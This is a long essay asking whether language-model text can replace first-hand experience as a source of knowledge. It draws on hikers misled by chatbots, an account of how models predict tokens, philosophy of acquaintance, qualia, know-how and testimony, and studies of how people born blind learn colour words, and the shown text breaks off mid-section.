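# Can generated text replace first-hand experience as a source of knowledge?

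## What would it mean for generated text to replace experience?

People learn about the world by experiencing it and by listening to others who have. In the past few years, many have also begun to ask language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to answer people. By June 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years before, according to the Pew survey in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). These programs write fluently about places, sensations, events and skills they have never experienced. Whether such text can replace experience is partly an old philosophical question about how much anyone can learn from words, and partly a new question about how people now use their phones.

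Suppose a walker is planning a day on a mountain path that crosses a fast stream on a footbridge and then climbs to an exposed ridge. There is a rumour in the village that the bridge is down. The walker wants a fact (whether the bridge is down), some idea of a feeling (what it is like to be on the ridge) and a skill (how to ford the stream without falling if the bridge is gone). The walker can go and find out, ask someone who has been, or ask a language model.

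People do plan mountain trips this way, sometimes with bad results. At the end of August 2026, three novice hikers were stranded on Mount Shasta in California after relying heavily on Google's Gemini for their route and packing list. In ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), the sheriff's office says Gemini told them to bring far too little food and water. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), Nick Meyers, who runs the Forest Service's climbing and avalanche center there, says the information "wasn't terrible" and that the hikers had poor mountain sense. They can both be right, since a better packing list would have fixed the shortage of food and water but not the poor mountain sense. Great Walks' *A.I leads Polish hikers astray* (2026) describes two hikers in the Tatra Mountains who asked ChatGPT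 for a faster route. It directed them onto a steep, exposed ridge traverse that takes scrambling skill and a head for heights, neither of which they had.

### Going, asking, and asking a model

First-hand experience, also called primary experience, means perceiving, undergoing or doing something oneself, as the walker does who stands at the stream and sees two stone piers with no footbridge between them. The psychologist Edward Reed, who spent much of his career defending first-hand experience, thought of it as something people do. *Defending Experience* (Reed, 1997) describes a stream of activities: looking, listening, feeling, scrutinizing and checking. Reed contrasted it with processed information, which somebody else has already selected and packaged. Schroeder's *Trapped in a Fortune-Cookie Factory with no Stories to Tell* repeats one of Reed's illustrations of the difference. Someone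 who stares at a photograph of a face for long enough starts learning about the photograph, such as its grain and colour, whereas someone looking at the face itself can always find out more about the face. Schroeder isn't convinced, because a face can also hide things about its owner, and he would assume limits in both cases. His objection seems fair for faces, but Reed's contrast holds up rather well for footbridges, since a walker at the stream can notice ice on the stepping stones that nobody had thought to ask about.

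Testimony is any spoken or written report by which one person learns something from another. What a hut warden tells a walker over the phone counts, and so does a guidebook or a notice on a gate. In each case, somebody chose to make the claim, and the walker could at least in principle ask how they know.

Generated text is text that a language model composes and whose claims no human chose or vouched for. If a hiker crosses a ridge, dictates her notes to a chatbot, reads the tidied version and posts it as her own account, it is still testimony, because she vouches for the claims even though the model worded them. But ten thousand model-written route descriptions that a website publishes without anyone on its staff reading them are generated text, even if they carry an author's name. Philosophers of testimony disagree about whether text that nobody vouches for can pass on knowledge at all.

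### How a language model composes an answer

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes how a language model is trained. During training, the model receives a sentence with the end missing, such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", and guesses the next word. Early guesses are largely random. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large sets of numbers that determine its output, to make good guesses more likely. Over millions of sentences, the guesses improve a great deal. According to OpenAI, the finished model keeps only the weights and no copies of the sentences.

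Answering a question uses the same machinery. The software cuts the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next:

P(next token | text so far)

The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

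Suppose the walker asks about the footbridge, and the model has so far written "The bridge is currently". It might then give "open" a probability of, for illustration, 0.5 and "closed" 0.3, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The 0.5 measures how well "open" continues this sort of text, given what the model has learned about bridges and how people write about them, not the chance that the bridge is open. The two probabilities may be close for a famous bridge that many people have described accurately, but unrelated for an obscure one. And because the software picks each token at random according to these probabilities, a walker who asks twice can get two different answers even though the bridge hasn't changed.

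In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) imagines giving a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was". He writes that we are in effect asking which words are likely to follow in the vast public body of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer, just as "the Shire" is a good answer to a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. The model arrives at both answers in the same way, although the first is true because of what happened on the Moon and the second because of what Tolkien wrote.

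### Where human experience gets in

None of this means that experience is absent. It comes in by several routes, and for the walker they are worth very different amounts.

The biggest link between generated text and first-hand experience is the training text. OpenAI collects public webpages, forums, blogs and posts, some of them written by people who crossed the ridge last September. Philosophers use the word *grounding* for a link between words and things that runs through perception or action, and not only through other words. Shanahan accepts that a language model has a borrowed kind of grounding, which comes "indirectly and parasitically" through the humans who wrote the training data. This grounding is limited to what people wrote down in public, which excludes the warden's phone calls. Some of the training text also doesn't come directly from anyone's experience, because OpenAI trains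 on synthetic data that its own models help to produce, partly to fill in areas where human data is sparse, as it is for a seldom-walked hill path.

AI companies also pay people to compare a model's answers and pick the better one, then train the model further on those choices. Shanahan says the model now produces the likely words "that users and raters would most approve of". He thinks this skews the underlying prediction without changing what sort of thing it is. For the ford, a lot presumably depends on the raters, because those who have waded a cold river will mark down bad advice about it, while the rest can only reward advice that sounds sensible.

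Images are a third route. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes trillions of tokens of text, image, audio and audiovisual content, and a photograph of the ridge can show details that no walker has described. Shanahan also worried that a program that correctly labels a picture of a dog may be responding to the kennel rather than the dog. He was writing about the systems of 2022. Today's systems handle images far better, but a higher score doesn't by itself show why their labels are correct.

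For the bridge, though, looking things up matters most. When a system searches the web, the software adds what it finds to the text so far, and the model continues predicting from there. If the warden's notice says the bridge is closed, "closed" becomes by far the most likely next word. Without a search, the model has only its training, which ends on a particular date. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, that date was June 2026. If a flood washed the bridge away in October, the model's weights can't reflect it. In July 2026, during a summer of construction at Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, the local news site Buckrail passed on the park's warning that AI may be out of date or name the wrong trail, along with its advice to check the official website or talk to a ranger.

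### How cut off is the text?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a walk through a graph of words, where each step follows a learned probability and none is checked against the world. They coin "Epistemia" for the result, in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and readers feel they know something without having judged it. They argue that even search tools and databases make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing".

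In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) accept the warning but reject the comparison behind it. They point out that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a bare model, without the search tools, the users who read its output, or the organizations that decide what to do with it. This makes the machine look cut off. Astronomers learn from telescopes, which don't perceive anything, because they know what a telescope does and check its output. Cabitza and Colombo would ask which job people have given the machine and who still verifies the results.

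Cabitza and Colombo have the stronger argument about the footbridge. Current systems search, run programs and operate computers, and some gather their own observations; Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations. Suppose a system fetches the latest reading from a river gauge just above the ford. The water level determined that number, perhaps ten minutes ago, with no human witness. It would be odd to call a sentence reporting it "disconnected from experience" in the same sense as a sentence the model produced from its weights alone. Even Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that outside mechanisms can constrain a model's output to match the facts.

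So the connection is a matter of degree, and it can vary within a single answer. The water level may come from the gauge and the closure from the warden's notice, while the remark that the ridge is "airy but manageable" comes only from how people tend to write about ridges. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a point here, because the walker reads all of it in the same even, confident prose.

### Three claims in one question

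"Generated text is replacing experience" can mean at least three things, and people often argue for one of them with evidence for another.

*Substitution in principle* is the claim that generated text gives a person the same knowledge as experience would. *Substitution in practice* is the claim that people consult generated text when they would otherwise have looked or tried for themselves, or asked someone who had. *Loss of supply* is the claim that people make, share or can find fewer first-hand reports because generated text has taken their place.

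Generated text can easily replace experience in principle without replacing it in practice. A system might read the warden's notices every morning and always be right about the bridge. For that one fact, it could replace experience in principle. But if the local walkers don't trust it, and they keep ringing the warden and writing up their trips afterwards, then nothing has changed in practice and the supply of reports continues.

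Substitution in practice can happen without the other two. Suppose the system is bad. It has no search tool, it says the bridge is open because most bridges are, and its advice on fording doesn't make people any better at it. Walkers use it anyway, because it is quick and the warden is slow to answer the phone. They get wet, then go home and post angry, detailed reports.

Readers can lose the supply of first-hand reports even if nobody relies on generated text in their place. Suppose thousands of generated trip reports fill the search results for this valley. Walkers recognise them as worthless and ignore them. But the one real report, from the man who turned back at the broken bridge on Sunday, is now on page nine, where no one will see it. Some regulars stop posting because nobody reads their reports.

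*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that these systems only transmit, reliably, knowledge that humans have already evaluated. If that is roughly right, a model's answers about a valley will slowly become outdated once walkers stop writing about it, at least until another source, such as a camera, provides new observations.

### What would count as evidence

One correct answer is weak evidence that text can substitute for experience in principle. A model that always writes "closed" will be right about every broken bridge. A better test is to ask again after the bridge is repaired and see whether the answer changes. For the ridge and the ford, the test should be of the person. One group could read about crossing a river while another practises it, and then both could try to cross a stream. There is no such obvious test for the feeling, and much of the argument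 about it is philosophical because it depends on whether the person who finally reaches the ridge learns something that no description had given them.

Many figures bear on how often people substitute generated text for experience, but most measure something slightly different. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports from OpenAI's figures that about one in five consumer messages to ChatGPT now seek information. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) puts practical advice at 28.1% of requests, the largest use. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million conversations from an opt-in American panel, finds that one in ten is mainly about health. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) quotes the superintendent of Grand Teton as saying that the share of visitors who report using AI for travel information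 "went from zero to 26%" in about a year.

These figures show that people ask chatbots, but not what they would have done otherwise, and the claim depends on that. Meyers told Peterson that his office sees plenty of visitors who do no research. If some of them now ask a chatbot, it has replaced nothing. Peterson also mentions a 16-year-old in British Columbia who needed a helicopter after planning a hike with the chatbot Claude. News stories emphasized Claude, but he later said he had also used Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, so he seems to have added a source rather than replaced one. All of these people still went up the mountain, so if generated text displaced anything in their case, it was probably a call to the ranger station.

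Rescue statistics don't help much either. Mount Shasta averages about a dozen rescues a year and 2026 looks ordinary, while Wyoming had 312 search-and-rescue calls by October, against 466 in all of 2025. These figures are relevant to whether AI advice is getting more people hurt, but walkers could rely on a chatbot instead of a warden and still come home safe. Better evidence would come from asking people what they stopped doing, or from comparing calls to ranger stations before and after a chatbot became common among visitors.

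Loss of supply can be measured by counting first-hand reports over time. The count could fall for unrelated reasons, though. The path may have gone out of fashion, or its regulars may have moved to a private group chat. A researcher would want to compare subjects on which language models answer well with subjects on which they answer badly, and see whether reports decline faster in the first group. Findability needs a separate check, because a report can exist without people being able to find it. A researcher could pick some reports that real walkers wrote, search for them using the words a stranger would type, and see whether any come up.

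## What can only first-hand experience teach?

Suppose the walker reads everything ever written about the ridge and then climbs it. Most people would expect the walker to learn something at the top. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what that is. Their answers matter here because they describe the limit of what any text could teach, whether a warden or a language model wrote it.

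### Acquaintance and description

In *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description*, Bertrand Russell distinguished two ways of knowing a thing. People are acquainted with something when they are "directly aware of the object itself", as when they see a colour or hear a noise. They know a thing by description when they know that exactly one thing fits some phrase. For example, a voter can know that the candidate with the most votes will win without knowing which candidate that is. Russell also gave the example of Bismarck, who could think about himself directly. His friends knew him through what they saw and heard of him, and everyone since has relied on descriptions such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire".

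Someone who has never visited the valley can know from the warden's report that the footbridge below the hut is down, because the description "the footbridge below the hut" refers to only one bridge and the report is true. People know about the past and distant countries in much the same way, and without such descriptions nobody would know much beyond their own experience.

But Russell also held that any proposition a person can understand must consist "wholly of constituents with which we are acquainted". A description of something new therefore has to use things the reader has already met. He thought that people are acquainted with colours, noises and feelings but never with physical objects, so even a walker standing knee-deep in the stream would know it only by description. Few philosophers today go that far, but Russell's condition is still useful for thinking about the ridge. If a description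 works by recombining things the reader has already met, it may fail when the reader has met nothing suitable.

### Mary and the tomato

Frank Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, imagined a scientist in roughly that position. Mary has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and learns every physical detail of what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky, down to how the lungs and vocal cords produce the sentence "The sky is blue". Then somebody lets her out. Jackson thought it "just obvious" that she would learn something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry sets out his argument in three steps:

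1. Before her release, Mary has all the physical information about human colour vision.
2. There is some information about human colour vision that she does not have before her release.
3. Therefore, not all information is physical information.

Jackson imagined Mary, who has read all the physical facts about color vision but has never seen color, to refute physicalism, the view that everything in the world, minds included, is physical. For the question of whether text can replace experience, only his claim that Mary learns something when she first sees a red tomato matters. Her reading is complete and free of mistakes, so if she does learn something, better books of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

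Mary has read only physical science, and she might have learned more about red from novels, or from friends who could describe it to her. Jackson's less famous example partly answers this objection. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees one. He sorts a batch of ripe tomatoes into the same two piles every time, even after someone shuffles them while he is blindfolded. Jackson supposes that Fred has often tried to teach his friends the difference and failed. They still don't know what he sees, although he has seen both colours himself and can reliably tell them apart.

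Both of these are invented stories, and Jackson chose how they end. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks he got Mary's ending wrong. Dennett argues that if someone tried to trick her with a blue banana, she would notice at once, because she knows everything about what colours do to people. Many philosophers doubt this. Even if Dennett is right, his Mary needs all the physical knowledge there could be, far more than a walker can get from a guidebook. The nearest real case may be Knut Nordby, a psychologist who specialised in colour vision and saw no colour, though studies of people born blind are a better guide to how much people can learn from hearing others talk.

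### What does Mary gain?

David Lewis thought that Mary gains abilities but no information. His *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983) uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. People who have tasted it can recognise and imagine the taste, and can reliably predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lessons can't give anyone these abilities, and Lewis asked "who would have thought that they could?" He credited the idea to Laurence Nemirow, who held that knowing what an experience is like is knowing how to imagine having it.

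Lewis also described a machine with two halves. One stores what people tell it, reasons with it and answers questions. The other makes a template of any pattern it is shown and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. The machine need not be able to make a template from a description alone. If it can't, being shown the pattern gives it the ability to recognise that pattern but no new information. Lewis suggested that people "might be rather like that".

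If so, a walker who has studied the ridge thoroughly may know every fact about it and still be unable to imagine standing there or predict whether they will enjoy it. That is a serious gap, because they probably read about the ridge to make that prediction.

But words can sometimes supply the ability too. Earl Conee imagined Martha, who has seen burgundy red and fire red but never cherry red, and who is extremely good at visualising shades between ones she knows. Someone tells her that cherry red lies midway between the other two. She can now imagine cherry red, but Conee argued that she doesn't know what it is like to see it until she does imagine it. This was his objection to Lewis and Nemirow, because Martha has the ability without the knowledge. The example also counts against Lewis's remark about lessons, since a single sentence gave Martha the ability, though only because she had already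 seen the colours on either side.

Conee thinks Mary gains acquaintance, a third kind of knowledge separate from facts and abilities. He treats it as the most direct awareness of a thing that a person can have, which for a quality such as redness means experiencing it. While still in her room, Mary could have known every truth about red experiences, including when other people have them. When she sees red, she becomes familiar with the experience itself. This answer is the least favorable to descriptions, because no sentence could supply that familiarity, however well written. It also makes the loss rather small, since the reader's beliefs can still be true and complete. Brie Gertler objects that a physicalist such as Conee can't explain why having an experience should be the most direct way to know it, while someone who believes in non-physical qualities can. Her objection counts against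 Conee's physicalism, but a reader who has never had the experience lacks the familiarity either way.

Most physicalists prefer to say that Mary comes to know an old fact through a new concept. A person can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one, although both are Venus. In the same way, Mary already knew the facts about seeing red in the vocabulary of brain science, and now she knows them through a concept she could form only by seeing red. Similarly, a walker might know a good deal about fear of heights, including its effects on the pulse and legs, but fail to recognise it on the ridge.

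Martine Nida-Rümelin's variation on the story shows how experience and description can work together. Marianna leaves her black-and-white room for rooms with coloured chairs, tables and abstract paintings, but she never sees the sky or a picture of it. She now knows what it is like to see blue, but not that the sky looks blue to other people. If she had to choose which of four coloured slides matches the sky, she may well pick the red one. Someone could correct her by pointing at the blue slide. Likewise, a walker who has looked down from the top of a church tower may be able to learn what the ridge feels like from someone who says it feels the same.

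Derek Ball and Michael Tye doubt that Mary needs the experience to have the concept, because people often borrow concepts from other speakers, and Mary could have borrowed "red" from people who talked to her in the room. Torin Alter answers that borrowing a concept isn't the same as mastering it. His distinction applies to someone who has learned the word "exposed" from climbing blogs, who can repeat true sentences about exposed ridges and still not know whether a particular ledge is what the climbers meant.

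Jackson later gave up his argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he writes that Mary learns nothing new about how things are, and he tries to explain why it seems otherwise. Finding out whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year takes a lot of collecting and comparing. He argues that sensory experience delivers similarly complicated information all at once, so people mistake it for information about some extra, non-physical quality. He still accepts that Mary goes from not knowing what seeing red is like to knowing it, but he now denies that she had to see red to get there, because false memory traces would have been enough. Lewis had likewise allowed for "counterfeit traces" of Vegemite. So experience may not be strictly necessary, but neither of them gives any reason to think that reading leaves the right kind of trace.

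### Knowing partly what it is like

People often use words to tell others what an experience is like. Karl Marlantes wrote *What It Is Like to Go to War* partly for young people who might have to fight and for politicians who might send them. *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* (Cath, 2018) takes this use of words seriously. It also mentions the philosopher Nancy Sherman, who has never been to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans. In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) insisted that people who haven't smelled a skunk don't know what it's like, but it would be strange to say that Sherman has learned nothing about what war is like.

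Cath solves this by grading the knowledge. Someone with gold-standard knowledge of how war feels has been to war and attended to the feeling. Someone with bronze-standard knowledge knows truths about how war feels but can't connect them with any feeling of their own. Cath's example of silver, the grade between them, is an ambulance officer who has faced badly injured and sometimes violent people, and who learns from veterans' accounts which parts of her work resemble combat. She can then think of war as feeling partly *like this*, using her own memory as a sample. Reading can give people bronze-standard knowledge, and silver if they have suitable memories, but not gold.

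Silver knowledge comes in degrees, depending on how much the experience described has in common with one the reader has had. A roofer learns more than an accountant from reading that the ridge feels like a wet roof in a wind. People can also improve this knowledge by learning more truths about the experience. Someone who has studied only soldiers' guilt and shame knows less about war than someone who has also studied their camaraderie.

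This seems to describe the ridge better than a flat yes or no, but it depends heavily on the comparison. If the ridge is nothing like a wet roof, the roofer gets a vivid but wrong idea of it, and may trust that idea more than the accountant trusts his vague one. A language model can produce any number of such comparisons, but their quality probably depends on whether people who knew both experiences wrote about them.

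In *What Imagination Teaches*, Amy Kind (2020) argues that skilled imaginers can work up to imagining experiences radically different from any they have had, through what she calls imaginative scaffolding. This is a more optimistic claim than Cath's argument needs. Kind accepts that experience may be the best teacher, but thinks imagination "comes in a close second". The example of Martha and cherry red suggests how scaffolding could work for colours. It's harder to see how an imaginer could know the result was accurate without having the experience and comparing the two.

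### Can anyone choose an experience in advance?

The walker wants to know what the ridge is like in order to decide whether to go. L. A. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) begins with a decision about whether to accept Dracula's offer to make you a vampire. You have toured the castles and talked to his minions, who think the choice is easy, but you still don't know what being a vampire is like. Becoming one would also change what you want, so the minions' recommendation reflects preferences you don't yet have.

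Paul's everyday case is having a first child. Cath reconstructs the central part of her argument from two premises. People can know what it is like to have a child only if they have had one, and they can judge the value of that experience, even approximately, only if they know what it is like. It follows that nobody can judge that value beforehand, so nobody can rationally choose to become a parent, or to stay childless, by imagining how parenthood would feel. Paul writes that a prospective parent can't determine the value "with any degree of accuracy at all".

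Critics, including Elizabeth Harman and Meena Krishnamurthy, reply that people can learn something about parenthood by babysitting, looking after younger siblings and talking to parents. Cath's grades make this reply more precise. If "know what it is like" means gold-standard knowledge, the first premise is true but trivial, since it means only that people who haven't had a child haven't had one. The second premise is then doubtful, because someone with good silver knowledge might well be able to make a rough estimate. For example, a person who has looked after a baby brother knows something about interrupted sleep and how much they would mind it.

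Other people's reports can also guide a choice without conveying the feeling. If nearly everyone who hates ladders also hated the ridge, a walker who hates ladders has a good reason to stay off it. Paul's argument doesn't rule this out, because she objects to choosing by imagining what the experience would be like. But such reports help most when they come from people similar to the one choosing, and a vampire isn't very similar to a human deciding whether to become one.

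According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague have been surveying expecting parents before and after the birth to find out whether new parents feel they have learned something profound that only the experience could have taught them. Many may well say yes, but that wouldn't show that they had chosen blindly, since people can be astonished by an experience whose value they predicted fairly well. The researchers could learn more by comparing how much parents expected to value the experience with how much they later did, and by checking whether those who had asked others about it made better predictions.

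The ridge is an easier case than either parenthood or Dracula. The walker can go a short way along it and turn back.

### Knowing how to cross the stream

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher of the mid-twentieth century, argued that knowing how to do something isn't a matter of knowing facts about it. If acting intelligently always required consulting a fact first, then choosing which fact to consult would also require consulting a fact, and so on without end. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, coined the term *tacit knowledge* for what people show in practice but can't fully put into words. Most cyclists, for example, don't know how they stay upright, and if asked they often give a wrong explanation.

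In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that know-how is knowledge of a fact. On their view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person knows how to do something when there is some way of doing it and the person knows that this is a way for them to do it. Cath adapts an example from their paper that raises a difficulty. Miguel points at a cyclist and tells Mary, who has never tried to ride, "That is a way for you to ride a bike." He's right and she believes him, but she still can't ride. Stanley and Williamson reply that to know how to ride, she must also know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means thinking of that way of riding in the same manner as someone who can use it.

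The same reasoning raises a problem for Lewis. If knowing how to imagine red is knowledge of a fact, then the ability Mary gains is factual knowledge, which is what Lewis wanted to avoid. Cath suggests Lewis could reply that Mary may have known the same fact in her room, but only in a theoretical way, and that seeing red lets her know it in a practical way.

The disagreement between Ryle and his critics makes little difference to someone reading about river crossings. Stanley and Williamson count know-how as knowledge of a fact, but Miguel could state that fact to Mary in one sentence and she still wouldn't be able to ride a bicycle. They explain this failure differently from Ryle, but on either account the sentence alone doesn't teach her to ride.

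Written instructions still help a walker ford a river. They can explain that it is safer to pick a wide, shallow place, undo the pack's waist strap, face upstream and lean on a pole. The most valuable advice may be about when not to cross, which takes no skill to follow. But reading doesn't teach a walker to feel through a boot that a stone is about to roll, or build the habit of shifting weight in time. Some people can discuss a craft as fluently as its practitioners without being able to practise it, so a walker who can talk well about fording still needs practice in the water, preferably somewhere shallow with a friend on the bank.

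### Taking someone's word for the view

The philosopher Richard Wollheim held that judgements of beauty must rest on first-hand experience of the thing judged, and that people can pass them on to one another only within narrow limits. Philosophers call this the acquaintance principle. Everyday speech gives it some support. If a walker spends an hour on a summit in thick cloud and then tells friends that the view is magnificent, the friends will feel cheated when they find out that the walker never saw it. The walker should have said that the view is *supposed* to be magnificent.

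Yet people rely on each other's taste constantly. They drive for hours to see a waterfall because a friend called it beautiful, which would be foolish if the friend's word gave them no reason to believe it. Aaron Meskin, one of Wollheim's critics, thinks that testimony about beauty can give knowledge but often fails to, simply because it is unreliable. Jon Robson also defends learning about beauty from others. Robert Hopkins has described a subtler way of siding with Wollheim, in which the friend's word can provide knowledge but some further rule forbids people to settle a question of beauty that way.

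Another defence of Wollheim appeals to understanding. Someone who takes the warden's word may know that the view is beautiful, but can't see what makes it so, or how the lake sets off the dark slope behind it. This seems the most plausible part of Wollheim's position, and it is consistent with the warden's word being useful, especially if the walker has agreed with the warden about other views. The word "breathtaking" in a generated answer is harder to use, because the walker can't tell whose taste it reflects, if anyone's.

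| Kind of knowledge | On the walk | Can words convey it? | Who disputes this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts known by description | The footbridge is down | Yes, if the reader has met the things the words stand for | Few dispute it for human reports; philosophers disagree about text that nobody vouches for |
| What an experience is like | Standing on the ridge | Partly, by comparison with the reader's own experiences | Lewis and Paul say no; Kind thinks imagination can get close |
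| The value of a new experience | Whether the ridge is worth climbing | Often well enough to choose | Paul, for experiences such as parenthood |
| Skill | Fording the stream | The steps, but not the ability | Ryle, against Stanley and Williamson, on whether the ability is knowledge of a fact |
| Beauty | The view from the top | Probably that it is beautiful, but not a full grasp of why | Wollheim says hardly at all; Meskin and Robson are more hopeful |

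## How much of the perceived world can be learned from words alone?

People born blind hear the same talk of red tomatoes and grey elephants as everyone else, but they have never seen a colour. Unlike Jackson's Mary, they are real, so psychologists can ask them what they know. Language models are a more extreme case, because some have learned only from text. Both show how much a learner can pick up from words about things it has never perceived.

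### Are a blind person's colour words empty?

John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand light or colour. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) retells his example of a blind person who learns that marigolds are yellow and can repeat the fact, but takes "yellow" to be the name of a texture.

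In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Thomas Cutsforth read words aloud to blind children and asked them to list what each thing was like. Children blind from birth gave visual attributes in 48% of their answers. He called this habit *verbalism* and thought it seriously harmed children's development by leaving their thinking blurred and cut off from anything they had perceived. But *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* (Chauvey, Hatwell and colleagues, 2012) also gives his figure for children who had lost their sight later, which was 65%. Those children had once seen things and used visual words even more, so a high figure can't by itself show that the words have no experience behind them.

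Later researchers judged blind children's understanding of words more favorably. Susanna Millar read blind and sighted children pairs of words such as "ball, round" and "snow, black" and asked whether the words went together. Sighted children got 2% wrong and blind children 4%, and from the age of ten the blind children did as well as the sighted ones. Millar also pointed out that sighted people get much of their knowledge second-hand too, and can understand the word "dragon" without having encountered one.

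Locke could have accepted nearly all of this. His blind person would pass Millar's test, since someone can know that snow goes with "white" without knowing what sort of thing white is. Dragons are also an easy case, because we can describe one in terms of lizards, wings and fire, and it's hard to think of anything similar we could use to describe white.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman gave a better answer to Locke in *Language and Experience* (1985). They studied a blind girl called Kelli who knew at four that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. Locke's blind person gets this wrong about marigolds. Kelli also knew that her dog was golden and that grass was green. Landau and Gleitman also found that young blind children understand that a person can look without seeing. Kim and colleagues note that other researchers have found that blind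 adults know orange is close to red and unlike blue.

Chauvey and colleagues asked ten adults blind from birth and ten blindfolded sighted adults to describe their parents, and the two groups used visual words about equally often. The blind group mentioned sounds, such as a reassuring voice, more often. When the same people described a toothbrush or a bunch of keys in their hands, words for touch dominated in both groups. The study is small, but it gives little support to Cutsforth's picture of people who talk about looks because they have lost contact with their own senses.

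### Sorting animals by how they look

Kim and colleagues studied how blind people learn about appearance. An obvious guess is that they remember what sighted people tell them, such as "elephants are grey". If so, blind people should know most about the features that sighted people find easiest to describe.

The researchers gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put them in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 means both groups ranked the pairs in the same order of similarity, and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

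To measure how easily a feature goes into words, the researchers looked at the labels that sighted people gave their piles, using a formula called Simpson's index:

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the total number of labels for an animal, and nᵢ is the number of times label i occurs. D is the chance that two labels picked at random are the same. If nine people out of ten say "grey" for the elephant and one says "brown", D is (9 × 8) / (10 × 9), or 0.8. If all ten use different words, D is 0.

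| Sorted by | Agreement between the two groups | A blind person's agreement with the sighted group | A sighted person's agreement with the sighted group | Simpson's index for sighted people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour, which was by far the easiest feature to describe, and most about shape, which was the hardest. The group figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because averaging over 20 people hides a lot of individual variation. On texture, for example, a typical blind person agreed with the sighted group much less than another sighted person did. Still, if blind people were relying on remembered descriptions, the order of agreement across features would be reversed.

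Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but can infer very little about whether they are red. Blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe was most different in shape, most sighted people (65%) chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. But 55% of them correctly inferred that sharks, being fish, have scales, while 75% of sighted participants said that sharks have skin. Shark scales are too fine to see easily.

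Kim and colleagues admit they can't rule out another explanation, which is that blind people have felt shapes and textures, but nobody can feel a colour. Locke thought a blind person could learn the shape of a statue from a description, but not its colour, so he would have predicted the same order.

Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis raised a different objection in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*. They doubted that sighted people ever say the things blind people have supposedly failed to remember. In 750 million words of film and television subtitles, the colour people mentioned most often was not the typical one for 23 of the 30 animals. For example, people say "white elephant" more than "grey elephant". Only a quarter of all mentions of an animal's colour gave the typical colour, presumably because speakers don't say what they assume everyone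 knows. Ostarek and colleagues also thought the rival theory was circular, because people who infer that an ostrich has feathers from its being a bird must first have learned that it is a bird, probably from talk.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Reply to Ostarek et al*, answered that blind people don't copy these odd frequencies. When blind participants named animals' colours, they gave the typical colour more often than the most common wrong one. Blind people seem to understand that "Pink Panther" is the name of a cartoon character and that a speaker who mentions a white crow is pointing out an exception.

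The reply shows that blind people do more than count which words occur together, but it doesn't fully defend the original argument. Kim and colleagues had reasoned that colour is easy to describe, so blind people would know animals' colours if they learned from descriptions. Ostarek and colleagues showed that sighted people can easily describe these colours but mostly don't. The same problem could affect any learner that depends on text, because writers may leave out the most ordinary facts about how things look.

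### Knowing why a stop sign is red

In 2021, Kim and colleagues tried to separate knowing an object's colour from understanding why it has that colour. They tested 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did.

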